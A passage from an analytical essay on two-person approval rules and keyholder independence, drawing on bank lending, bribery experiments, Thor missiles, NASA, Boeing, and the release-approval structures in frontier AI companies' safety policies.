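It also shows how much the second key depended on that employer. Risk managers were implicitly committed to accepting a certain share of applications, and a bank that wanted to lend more could have raised that share. In *Session on “Risk Management”*, a discussion of Berg's findings, DeYoung (2014) asks why the bank had not widened the second-key requirement during the previous boom, and suggests that it may not have been worth the cost then. A less charitable explanation is that managers accept a second key more readily when they want fewer loans. Berg's results are good evidence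 that a second key protects against over-eager loan officers, but they don't show whether it protects against managers who decide to lend recklessly.

### When both keyholders would gain

At Berg's bank, only one of the two approvers earned more from a bad loan. Economists have used bribery games to test what happens when both stand to gain. These experiments study the "four-eyes principle", which requires at least two people to take part in a decision. None of the games includes a superior, so they show how two equals behave without interference from above.

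Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, recruited 192 people in Munich. One player, the briber, could offer an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then return the favour at a cost of 4 units, which gave the briber 16 units and took 24 from the public. Other participants or a donation to a medical charity represented the public. The same players met for ten rounds.

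In some sessions two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and they decided again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. Any disagreement after that stopped the corrupt deal, so each official held a key.

Single officials completed corrupt deals in 25 per cent of cases. If two such officials had decided independently, both would have agreed about 6 per cent of the time. Instead, pairs completed deals in 47 per cent of cases when each official received the full bribe, and in 42 per cent when they shared it.

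When each official received the full bribe, they initially disagreed about whether to return the favour in 32 per cent of cases, but almost three-quarters of these disagreements ended in a corrupt deal. When they shared the bribe, just over half of the disagreements ended that way. Most arguments in their messages were about making more money, and only 12 per cent of statements mentioned the harm to others. The official who wanted to refuse usually gave in, although refusing would not have put her job at risk.

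The rules of the game may exaggerate this effect. An official gained most in a single round by keeping the bribe and doing nothing for it, so corruption was profitable only if both sides trusted each other over several rounds. Pairs seem to have understood this better than individuals, since they were more likely to reward large bribes and less likely to reward small ones. Deciding in pairs may help corrupt officials less where a bribe doesn't require such planning.

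Other experiments give mixed results. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals, both when paying bribes and when taking them. The study's dataset, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), lists 504 students from Germany and China. But *Do two bribe less than one* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) found that having two people decide together whether to pay a bribe made no difference when they played once and reduced bribery when they played repeatedly.

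Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, suggests an explanation. Partners could talk in the experiments that found more corruption, but not in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's. She tested the idea on 177 people, in a game where a bribe succeeded only if two officials both accepted it. Without messages, each official accepted half the bribes, and both accepted 25 per cent, as expected if they decided independently. With messages, individual officials were hardly more willing, at 52 per cent, but both accepted 41 per cent of the bribes. This is only modest evidence, because Horten's is a student seminar paper and the players earned snacks instead of money. Still, it shows how conversation can weaken a second key by making the two people's decisions match more often, even if neither becomes much more corrupt.

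These results suggest that removing a shared superior would not by itself make two keys independent. Two colleagues who both profit from an action, and can discuss it before they answer, may agree to it whoever they report to. Even under one superior, an organisation can reduce this problem by paying keyholders differently, as Berg's bank did, and by having each keyholder record a decision before hearing the other's. Neither measure would stop the superior from pressuring each keyholder separately.

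### What a superior still has to do

A second key may hinder the superior even if he can eventually obtain it, because he has to tell at least one other person what he wants. That person may ask an awkward question or know something he doesn't. The superior may also decide not to ask at all if he would be embarrassed to explain his reasons.

A keyholder who cannot block a superior's action may still deter it by being likely to report it. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the effect of being watched, with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when the game included a "Monitor", because players expected this person to expose them. The Monitor could also penalise players, which a subordinate usually can't do to her boss, but the experiment still supports the basic idea that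 likely exposure can deter wrongdoing.

A superior who expects to lose ten times as much from exposure as he would gain from a bad action should go ahead only if the chance of exposure is below one in ten. If involving a keyholder raises that chance from 5 to 20 per cent, her presence deters him even if she would have signed. Dismissing keyholders who refuse creates more witnesses, and they have less reason to protect him. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one of three will do so is about 49 per cent.

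A keyholder who signs is a less dependable witness against her superior, because exposing him would expose her as well. Pressuring her into signing can therefore give him more than permission to proceed, since her signature may make her an accomplice. It is safer for him than going ahead without her and leaving her free to report him.

Records are useful partly because they don't require anyone to be brave enough to speak up later. A dated refusal makes it hard for a superior to claim that nobody warned him, and if a different person's signature follows a day later, an investigator knows whom to question. At Enron, unsigned and partly completed approval forms helped show how little the reviewers had checked, but only after the money was gone. A record also can't deter a superior who controls the files or expects nobody outside to read them.

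Getting a second key also takes time, during which new facts can emerge and other people can organise, as the officials who threatened to resign in 2004 did. Even a week's delay could stop an accounting fraud that must be in place by the end of the quarter.

### False reassurance

All of these benefits depend on everyone else staying as careful as before. But other people may relax when they see two signatures, and a second approval may make a bad decision look sounder. The reviewers' approvals reassured Enron's law firm, and Betts and Waxman want their certificates to reassure officers.

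The reassurance of a second key does more harm than good when the keyholder stops too few bad actions to make up for the staff's reduced vigilance. Suppose that staff would stop 60 per cent of bad actions without a second key, but only 30 per cent if they knew that a keyholder was also checking. If she stops half of those the staff miss, 35 per cent get through, slightly fewer than the 40 per cent that would get through without her. But if the superior has pressed her until she stops only 10 per cent of them, 63 per cent get through, and the organisation would be safer without her. She does most harm when colleagues trust her signature without knowing that the superior has pressed her.

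There is some evidence that people behave differently when someone else is responsible for a check. At Berg's bank, people blamed excessive defaults on a "failure of risk management" rather than on the loan officers, who therefore had less reason to worry about defaults. Berg also cites experiments by Falk and Kosfeld in which people made less effort when they felt controlled, and work by Brown and colleagues showing that loan officers exaggerated favourable impressions of borrowers in response to internal checks. Berg's estimate already includes the effect of any such carelessness on loans that needed two approvals, and defaults on those loans still fell by more than half.

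Evidence about oversight at the top of an organisation is thinner. American banking reforms after the financial crisis led banks to set up risk committees and appoint chief risk officers. *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk* suggests that the reforms might have made some banks confident enough to take more risk, but also describes how they might have made others more cautious. This is a reason to test for false reassurance, but it doesn't prove that it happened.

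A second person may also ease the conscience of the people making a decision. *Intermediaries in corruption* (2013) reports an experiment in which go-betweens increased bribery by making it feel less wrong to both citizens and officials. The comparison with a second approver is loose, because a go-between arranges a deal and has no key to withhold. But a superior might find a doubtful order easier to give if someone else had to sign it too.

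The objection is therefore strongest against a keyholder who checks very little or whom the superior can easily overcome. It gives the superior's colleagues a reason to ask, before relying on a keyholder's signature, what she examined and whether she was free to refuse.

### Shared and separate superiors compared

Giving the keyholders separate superiors should have little effect on ordinary mistakes, unless it also changes their training or information. It may help against a forger, who would have to imitate both superiors if each keyholder waited for an order from her own. It might also discourage collusion by giving the keyholders different interests. It should help most against a superior's own bad decision, although he may still bypass the second keyholder or persuade her superior.

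| Source of the bad action | Two keys under a shared superior | Two keys under separate superiors |
|---|---|---|
| A keyholder's mistake | Good protection, except against errors that come from shared training or information | Slightly better if training and information also differ |
| A rogue keyholder | Good protection if the partner does not depend on him | Much the same, with less risk that he outranks his partner |
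| A forged order | Useful protection, but one convincing forgery may deceive both | Better if each keyholder needs an order from her own superior |
| Collusion between the keyholders | Weak protection, especially if both would gain and can confer | Better only if their interests differ or they have less chance to confer |
| The superior's own bad decision | Little power to block it, but some chance of deterring, exposing or delaying it | A real chance of blocking it, unless he can bypass the keyholder or win over her superior |

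## Giving the second key to someone with a different superior

Giving a keyholder a new superior helps only to the extent that the old one loses his powers to command her, dismiss her, control her pay and promotion, control the information she gets, and bypass her. Britain and the United States removed most of these powers when they shared control of a nuclear missile force. Banks, NASA and Boeing have tried less complete separations.

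### One key for each government

Between 1959 and 1963 the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated 60 American-built Thor nuclear missiles from bases in England. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1983), the record of the British Parliament, Britain owned and manned the missiles, while the United States supplied a small force that kept custody of the warheads.

The two countries agreed in February 1958 that any launch would be "a matter for joint decision by the two governments". Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, used official archives and RAF officers' recollections to work out what this meant in practice. Orders would travel down two channels at once, an American one from Strategic Air Command through an air division headquarters to the squadrons, and a British one from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command. In the last phase of a 15-minute countdown,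 after the crew had raised and fuelled the missile, authenticated codes would arrive and the officers would turn their keys. The RAF key started the launch and the US Air Force key armed the warhead.

Either government could therefore stop a nuclear launch by sending no order. Hering's problem was that one president's order reached both keys. An RAF officer might have obeyed a terrible order from London as readily as an American crew would obey one from Washington, but London's order would have reached only one key.

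The two locks were not as separate as the two sets of orders. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force began correcting the fault in every missile. Another RAF launch officer told Twigge and Scott that finding ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses rather than exploit them.

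The two vetoes were also unequal. The Thors never had permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming a warhead, so the American veto depended on a single officer and his lock. Twigge and Scott think British crews might have been able to arm the missiles themselves in a crisis. They find it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden a British refusal, since the rest of the launch crew was British.

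The American officers normally kept their keys in a safe, but wore them around their necks during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Time magazine described newspaper photographs of an American major wearing his keys this way, beside a picture of a switch marked "War" and "Peace". The pictures were supposed to reassure the public. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, written in 1961, records a Pentagon official's less reassuring story about a congressman who found the American key to some weapon hanging on a control-room wall. This may not have happened at a Thor base, because President Kennedy's science adviser told the same meeting that the United States seemed to be following legal procedures with the Thors in Britain.

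The American key could have been much stronger. Under the original plan, the Americans would have stored the warheads away from the missiles and fitted them only in a crisis, so British crews would have had no warhead to arm without American help. But making the missiles ready would have taken 57 hours from a central store, or 24 hours from stores at the main bases, compared with 15 minutes if the warheads were already in place. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960 the faster arrangement, with the warheads already in place, was chosen.

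That month, a memorandum to the US secretary of state, Christian Herter, pointed out that "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". Britain had a firing key too, so it could claim exclusive custody on the same grounds. James Ramey, the executive director of the congressional committee on atomic energy, similarly complained in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the United States had at most joint custody of the warheads. Defense Department officials had told Congress in 1958 that they would keep warheads separate from the missiles, and the committee officially learned of the two-key system only when it asked. Congress had thus amended the law expecting the American key to provide more control than it did.

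The keys also controlled only the launch itself. During the Cuban missile crisis, the head of Bomber Command, Air Marshal Kenneth Cross, had 59 of the 60 Thors brought to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the American authorities. American officers in Britain would have known, but the political scientist Scott Sagan found no sign that senior officials in Washington did. The United States could veto a launch but not this change in readiness, which might have alarmed the Soviet Union during the crisis.

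### Risk chiefs who report to the board

Few companies could run two separate chains of command down to the shop floor, but they can have one keyholder answer to the board of directors while the others answer to the chief executive. Banks have done this with the chief risk officer, whose job is to keep the bank from taking risks it cannot afford. A chief executive whom the board judges on growth may not welcome the officer's advice.

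Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested whether it mattered whom a bank's risk chief reported to. They recorded how American banks were organised in 2006, then tracked their share prices from July 2007 to December 2008 and their profits over 2007 and 2008. After allowing for differences in size, capital, earlier returns and other features, they found that banks whose risk chief reported to the board did significantly better than the others, while banks whose risk chief reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most other risk-management features they examined made no clear difference.

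Aebi and colleagues had a full sample of 372 banks, but they knew the reporting line at only 85. Most of those were large, and smaller banks seldom published it. When they checked 25 more banks at random, none had disclosed all the information the study needed. Even when an annual report names the risk chief's superior, readers can't tell from that who sets her pay or who can dismiss her. A board might receive her reports while the chief executive holds both powers.

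The other study that people often cite for independent risk chiefs, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), uses an index of risk management that does not record who the risk chief reported to. The index covers 72 large American bank holding companies, which together held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets. Four of its six parts concern the risk chief: whether the bank had one, whether she was an executive officer, whether she was among the five best-paid executives, and how her pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two measure the financial experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met.

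Banks that scored well on this index before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days each year. This is good evidence for giving risk chiefs high standing, but weaker evidence for giving them a separate superior, since a well-paid risk chief may owe her pay and rank to the chief executive.

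A problem for both studies is that cautious banks may choose strong risk chiefs. Suppose that half of all banks are cautious and lose 20 per cent in a crisis, and half are bold and lose 40 per cent, whatever the reporting line. Suppose also that the risk chief reports to the board at four in five cautious banks but only one in five bold ones. Banks with this arrangement would then lose 24 per cent on average and the others 36 per cent. The reporting line would look very valuable even though it had no effect.

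There is some evidence of this kind of selection. Banks with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade. If they had learned from their losses, they should have strengthened it more than other banks did, but they didn't. A bank's appetite for risk therefore seems fairly fixed, and may shape both its losses and its choice of risk chief.

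Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in caution. Banks still had lower tail risk in the year after their index rose. But a bank might have become more cautious and strengthened its risk management for the same reason. They accept that this is very hard to distinguish from an effect of the risk management itself, though further statistical tests suggested that changing caution was not the whole explanation. Aebi and colleagues recorded each bank's reporting line only once, before the crisis, and say they had no valid statistical instrument to solve the problem. Their result is a reason to take the reporting line seriously, but it does not show that changing it would make a bank safer.

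Later research has made risk chiefs look less reliable as a safeguard. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (*The Hazards of Expert Control*, 2017) found that large American banks expanded their use of risky new derivatives after appointing a risk chief. They suggest that other managers felt less need to watch the risks themselves, much as staff may check less carefully when they see a second signature. They studied the effect of appointing a risk chief, not of whom the chief reported to, so their finding conflicts with Ellul and Yerramilli's more than with Aebi and colleagues'.

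A strict risk chief may also be unpopular for years before anyone sees her value. Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between their index and a bank's yearly share returns outside the crisis. Aebi and colleagues point out that a bank whose risk chief holds it back during a boom may return less to shareholders than reckless competitors do. A board that judged her by the share price could dismiss her just when she was most useful.

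### NASA's technical authority

After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission found that two NASA centres had placed their safety staff under the organisations those staff were supposed to check. It recommended a safety office whose head would report to NASA's Administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency.

NASA set up the office, but gave it less than the commission had asked for. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven, because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during the launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that the head of safety still lacked direct authority over safety staff, whose funding came from the programmes and centres they served. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers worried about the foam had tried to get pictures of the wing. The board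 described the safety staff at the managers' meetings as "present but passive".

The board's main remedy was an independent technical authority. It would set the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could grant waivers from them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

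This would take more power from programme managers than a new reporting line would. Without control of funding, they could not punish a difficult engineer by cutting her budget. They also could not decide that foam damage was normal and leave her to prove otherwise. Thiokol's engineers faced roughly that burden of proof the night before Challenger's launch.

In 2005 NASA made its chief engineer the technical authority, and he delegated his powers to named engineers. NASA later moved much of this work to senior engineers at its centres, but kept it outside the programmes' lines of command and funding. An engineer who disagrees with a programme manager can take the dispute up a separate chain, although both chains end with the Administrator.

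In June 2006 a dispute over whether to launch the shuttle Discovery reached NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin. It would be Discovery's second flight since the accident, and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching because of the risk from foam. Griffin decided to launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor did not take their objections further, partly because the crew could take refuge in the International Space Station if the shuttle was too damaged to return. Discovery landed safely in July.

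The safe return does not show who was right, since even risky launches usually succeed. The reform allowed two senior officials to refuse without fear of the programme managers, and everyone knew that they had refused. But their refusal did not block the launch, because the superior they shared with the programme managers wanted it to go ahead.

The separation also weakened in places. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme to build a new rocket and crew capsule. Its report, *NASA Human Space Exploration*, found that people in two engineering and safety posts were also responsible for the independent oversight of those areas. In each post, one person therefore held the second key while also working for the programme. The office warned that cost and schedule pressure might impair these people's independence, and recommended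 that NASA stop combining the roles.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify American aircraft but has too few engineers to check every detail of a design, so it authorises some Boeing employees, known as unit members, to make many of the findings on its behalf. They apply the FAA's standards while working for the company that wants the approval. Of the four arrangements, this one leaves the keyholder closest to the people she checks, and it relies mostly on rules to protect her.

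Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A US House committee that investigated them obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016 of employees who did this work. In its final report, published in September 2020, the committee said that 39 per cent of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. We can't tell from the survey how often pressure changed an approval. The second figure is still troubling, because a regulator who relies on complaints will not hear from people who are afraid to complain.

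Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It prohibits Boeing's supervisors from interfering with unit members, for example by threatening them or giving them other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. The FAA must approve new unit members, who may speak to its staff directly. The law weakened Boeing's power to choose its keyholders and to control what the FAA heard from them, but Boeing remained their employer.

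In February 2024 an expert panel required by the law published its review. Boeing had by then reorganised the management of its unit members, and the panel found that this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Some opportunities remained, particularly in decisions about salary and whom to furlough first. A manager can retaliate against a unit member who refused to approve an aircraft by ranking her slightly lower at her next review, without mentioning the refusal.

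The pressure can also be much cruder. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for safety violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other violations, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the unit member had decided did not meet the standards, so that the company could keep to its delivery schedule. Congress had banned such interference about three years before the alleged incident. The case suggests that the ban did not end the pressure, though without the ban the FAA might have had less reason to treat the pressure as an offence.

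Later the same month the FAA gave Boeing back some of the authority it had withdrawn. FAA inspectors had themselves issued the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX since the crashes, and for each new 787 since 2022. Boeing and the FAA would now issue these certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare the faults found in Boeing's weeks with those found in its own, and a large difference would be a warning.

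The table shows how independent each arrangement makes the keyholder of whoever makes the decision she is checking. For Thor, that is the other government's leader; at a bank, it is the chief executive; at NASA, it is the programme manager; and at Boeing, it is the company's management.

| Power | Thor missiles | Risk chief reporting to the board | NASA's technical authority | Boeing's unit members since 2020 |
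|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Removed | Removed if only the board directs her | Removed | Limited by the ban on interference |
| Dismissal | Removed | Depends on the bank | Removed | Weakened, but Boeing is still the employer |
| Pay and promotion | Removed | Depends on the bank | Removed | Mostly remains |
| Information | Reduced, though allies may rely on the same warnings | Mostly remains | Reduced | Reduced by direct contact with the FAA |
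| Bypass | Very hard for the Americans, less so for British crews | Remains unless the bank's rules require her approval | Removed, but the Administrator can overrule both sides | Against the rules, though a manager may try another unit member |

### What independence costs

A superior may share less information with a keyholder he doesn't control. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a chief executive who gets better advice if he tells the board more, but who also gives it more reason to interfere. He may therefore tell a very independent board less. An independent reviewer has the same problem if she relies on the people she reviews for information. This is partly why the FAA uses Boeing's engineers, who know the aircraft far better than an outsider could. Moving them to the FAA's payroll would protect their salaries from Boeing, but after some years they would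 know less about how Boeing builds aircraft.

Delay was the main drawback of a stronger American key to the Thors, and both air forces thought it too great. Deadlock is a related danger. Cross later recalled that he could not reach Strategic Air Command by telephone during the Cuban crisis, though one of his own senior officers remembered continuous contact. If Cross was right and the crisis had become a war, British officers might have been unable to launch the Thors while they waited for the American order. Two keyholders under one superior can at least ask him to settle a disagreement.

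Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends on how common bad actions are. Suppose that a keyholder under the superior's control stops 20 per cent of the bad actions he wants and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the good ones. If she moves to another superior, she stops 80 per cent of the bad ones and blocks 5 per cent of the good ones, because she is freer to refuse but knows less. If one proposal in 1,000 is bad, then out of 100,000 proposals she will stop 60 more bad ones and block about 4,000 more good ones. The move is worthwhile only if a bad action does at least 67 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a good one. A nuclear launch or the loss of a shuttle could easily be that harmful, but a doubtful expense claim would not be. If one proposal in ten were bad, she would stop 6,000 more bad ones and block only 3,600 more good ones, so the move would make sense even for fairly minor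 harms.

The new superior may also come to want what the old one wanted. Regulators who deal with one large company for years may start to see its deadlines as their own. The House committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing and overruled the FAA's own specialists, including a dispute over protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. The specialists did not answer to Boeing, but that did not help because their own superiors had become too sympathetic to the company.

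### Everyone answers to someone

A sceptic might say that separate superiors only move the problem up a level. The risk chief answers to the board, and the board to the shareholders. NASA's engineers and programme managers both answer to the Administrator, who answers to the president. If keyholders who share any superior, however distant, can't provide a real second key, then hardly any organisation has one, and adding another layer of supervision won't create one.

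A shared superior can obtain both approvals only if he is close enough to learn of the decision and press both keyholders in time, and interested enough to want to. The objection wrongly assumes that merely having a shared superior is enough.

The keyholder in the earlier example stops 80 per cent of bad actions when she is free from pressure and 20 per cent when someone with power over her wants her approval. Suppose the head of a division wants 100 bad actions over several years. If she works for him, she stops 20. If she works for the head of another division and both heads answer to the same chief executive, she is under pressure only when the chief executive also wants the action and gets involved. If that happens in 5 cases out of 100, she stops 77, only 3 fewer than if nobody could pressure her.

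If the chief executive wants all 100 actions and presses her every time, she again stops only 20, and her separate reporting line within the company achieves nothing. A line that works well against a division head may therefore fail completely against a chief executive, so an organisation has to choose the line according to whose bad decisions it wants to stop.

Thor's two keys were well separated because no commander stood above both the president and the prime minister. During the negotiations, the Americans had wanted to place the missiles within a wider alliance framework, and the similar Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey did come under NATO's Supreme Allied Commander in Europe. Because the Thors stayed outside his command, no single officer could send the order to both keyholders. The president and the prime minister could still have agreed on a terrible launch, but each would have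 had to persuade the other, and neither could have dismissed the other for refusing.

In 2006, NASA's Administrator was too involved in shuttle launches for the engineer to be truly independent of the programme manager. He attended to each launch personally and had a space station to finish before the shuttles retired. He probably would not have known or cared about an ordinary waiver on a minor part, and in that case the engineer would have been independent enough.

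A bank's board is meant to be close to the risk chief, so its interests matter a great deal. Aebi and colleagues describe a study by Beltratti and Stulz of 98 banks in several countries, in which those with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis. Beltratti and Stulz think these boards had pushed their banks to take risks that shareholders seemed to want. A risk chief who reported to such a board instead of an ambitious chief executive would still have answered to people who wanted the same profits. The same doubt applies to the board of an AI company that hopes to gain from a release.

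A superior who is too remote to pressure a keyholder may also be too remote to protect her. Congress is the nearest body with power over both Boeing and the FAA, and it has little reason to want any particular aircraft approved. But it changed the law only after two crashes, and it cannot sit in on a unit member's salary review, as Boeing's managers still can.

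## AI safety officers who report to the chief executive

The chief executive of a leading AI company follows the progress of a new model, often announces its release himself and may be counting on the revenue. The people who judge whether the model is too dangerous to release usually work for him. Whether they hold a second key depends on rules that the companies have mostly written themselves.

### What the companies have put in writing

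Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have each published a policy on the catastrophic harm their models might cause, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such policies have become a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

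The table compares the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a release | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who reviews the risks | Internal experts draft a report and colleagues criticise it | The Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body, working from a written safety case |
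| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates | The governance body decides whether the safety case is adequate |
| Whether the reviewer can block a release | The officer apparently can | No, the group only recommends | The body apparently can, if the model has reached a dangerous level of capability |
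| Who appoints the reviewer | Not specified | Company leadership | Not specified |
| Who can dismiss the reviewer | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| What happens if they disagree | Not specified | Leadership can reject the recommendation | Not specified |

None of the three policies protects the reviewer's job. Chief executives can normally hire and dismiss staff, so they presumably keep that power over a reviewer unless a policy takes it away.

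Google DeepMind's rule is hard to assess without knowing who sits on the governance body. An earlier version of the framework gave examples, including the laboratory's AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, and a Google-wide compliance council. Legg works under Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Members of the Google-wide council may answer to other executives, which would make them better placed to refuse Hassabis, though not the head of Google.

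Meta and xAI have committed to less, and neither clearly gave a safety officer a veto. Meta's February 2025 framework left the final judgement of risk to "senior-level decision-makers". In its August 2025 framework, xAI planned to make named "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since it adopted the first version of its policy in September 2023. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post first. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. The current policy doesn't name the officer.

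Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the chief executive and the officer decided together whether a model was still below the capability levels that called for stronger safeguards. Anthropic kept the joint decision in the 2026 version, although it rewrote most of the rest. Staff now draft a Risk Report on the company's models and send it to both for "final review and approval". The two then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. The officer's listed duties also include approving relevant decisions to develop or release models.

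Anthropic does not state that a refusal by either the chief executive or the safety officer is enough to stop a release, or say who would settle a disagreement between them. The natural reading is that both must approve, which would make the officer a keyholder. But an officer who refused might have to defend her right to refuse as well as her judgment of the model.

In the nuclear cases, the president needed two other people's approval, but Anthropic's chief executive holds one of the two keys himself, so he needs only one other person's approval.

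The officer has some protection against a change in the rules. She and the chief executive propose amendments to the policy, but the board has to approve them. She also interprets the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out and receives reports of breaches. A chief executive who wanted to exclude her from a release would have to persuade her that it didn't need her approval, or ignore her interpretation.

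The timing of the reports leaves more room for a bypass. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis of that model, but the policy sets out no approval steps for that analysis. The officer's general duty to approve "relevant" decisions presumably covers the release. When Anthropic starts using a powerful model internally between reports, the next report has to discuss whether that decision was reasonable, but by then the model is already in use.

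### A broader question for the officer

The 2026 rewrite also changed what the officer has to decide. As GovAI explain, the original policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required, and Anthropic promised to pause if the protections weren't ready in time. Under that policy, the officer could check whether stated conditions held. Now the company must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and it may take its competitors into account.

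Anthropic says it made the change because a careful company cannot make the world safe by stopping alone. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, but an officer who accepts it has to weigh much the same things as the chief executive. Before the Challenger launch, Robert Lund began to think like a manager only after a senior manager's remark, whereas the officer's role under Anthropic's policy already includes judging benefits.

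A fixed standard is also easier to defend to a superior. An officer who refuses because a required safeguard is missing can point to the requirement, while one who refuses because the benefits seem too small can only offer her own judgement against the chief executive's. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle. He expects the policy to have some influence on Anthropic's choices, but gives less weight than usual to its exact wording.

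However, the old standard was already becoming less definite. In February 2026, while it was still in force, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessment depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". An officer applying the old standard would therefore have faced some of the same difficulty, since her superior could have disputed whether a model had crossed the threshold.

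Under the one firmer commitment that remains, Anthropic will delay development and release if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor with a model capable of automating AI research. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This gives the officer a definite ground for refusing, but only while the company believes it has a significant lead, and the chief executive may be the person best placed to judge this.

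### Pressure on a founder

The chief executive's power to dismiss a safety officer probably matters less when the officer is a founder. McCandlish and Kaplan had reputations of their own and, unlike a finance chief who signs because she needs the job, did not depend on their positions. If either had left over a safety dispute, the departure would have been very hard to hide.

A founder serving as safety officer is more likely to agree with the chief executive. Founders chose to build the company with him, probably own valuable shares in it and may agree with his reasons for keeping it at the frontier. In Tsebelis's terms, such an officer may be largely absorbed, meaning that his veto adds little to the chief executive's, even if nobody could intimidate him. The officer would still catch errors, and might refuse a release that plainly betrayed their shared aims. A professional safety officer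 from outside might disagree more often, but would be easier to dismiss.

Anthropic's October 2024 disclosure shows the kind of problem an internal check readily finds. The company said it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The chief executive had no reason to want these lapses, and the company judged that they posed minimal risk.

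Other employees may make it harder for the two keyholders to approve something reckless. Anthropic promises to show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 staff and a lightly redacted version to most of the rest. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the company won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. If each of 200 readers had an independent 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm about a serious fault, there would be about an 87 per cent chance that at least one did. Colleagues who own shares in the same company are not really independent, and they can react only to faults they can see in the report. Still, they far outnumber the few officials who knew about the surveillance programme in 2004.

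Anthropic's policy requires that a complaint about the safety officer reach a board member. It has no matching rule for a complaint about the chief executive, though Anthropic also has a separate, longer policy on reporting and retaliation, updated in early 2026.

Anthropic does treat the chief executive as a possible danger in another part of the policy. It recommends that developers whose systems can automate AI research prevent any insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around limits on the internal use of models. In 2024 it also planned to require several people to authorise access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and that a thief would need to copy. That plan is close to the two-person rule and well suited to guarding against a rogue engineer. The recommendation about chief executives is more ambitious, but it is one of the industry-wide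 measures that Anthropic won't commit to adopting alone.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

In December 2023, OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group in a trial version of its framework, describing it as "a cross-functional advisory body", meaning that its members come from different parts of the company. The group gives advice but doesn't hold a key.

Staff now prepare one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards against misuse. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews both, judges the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

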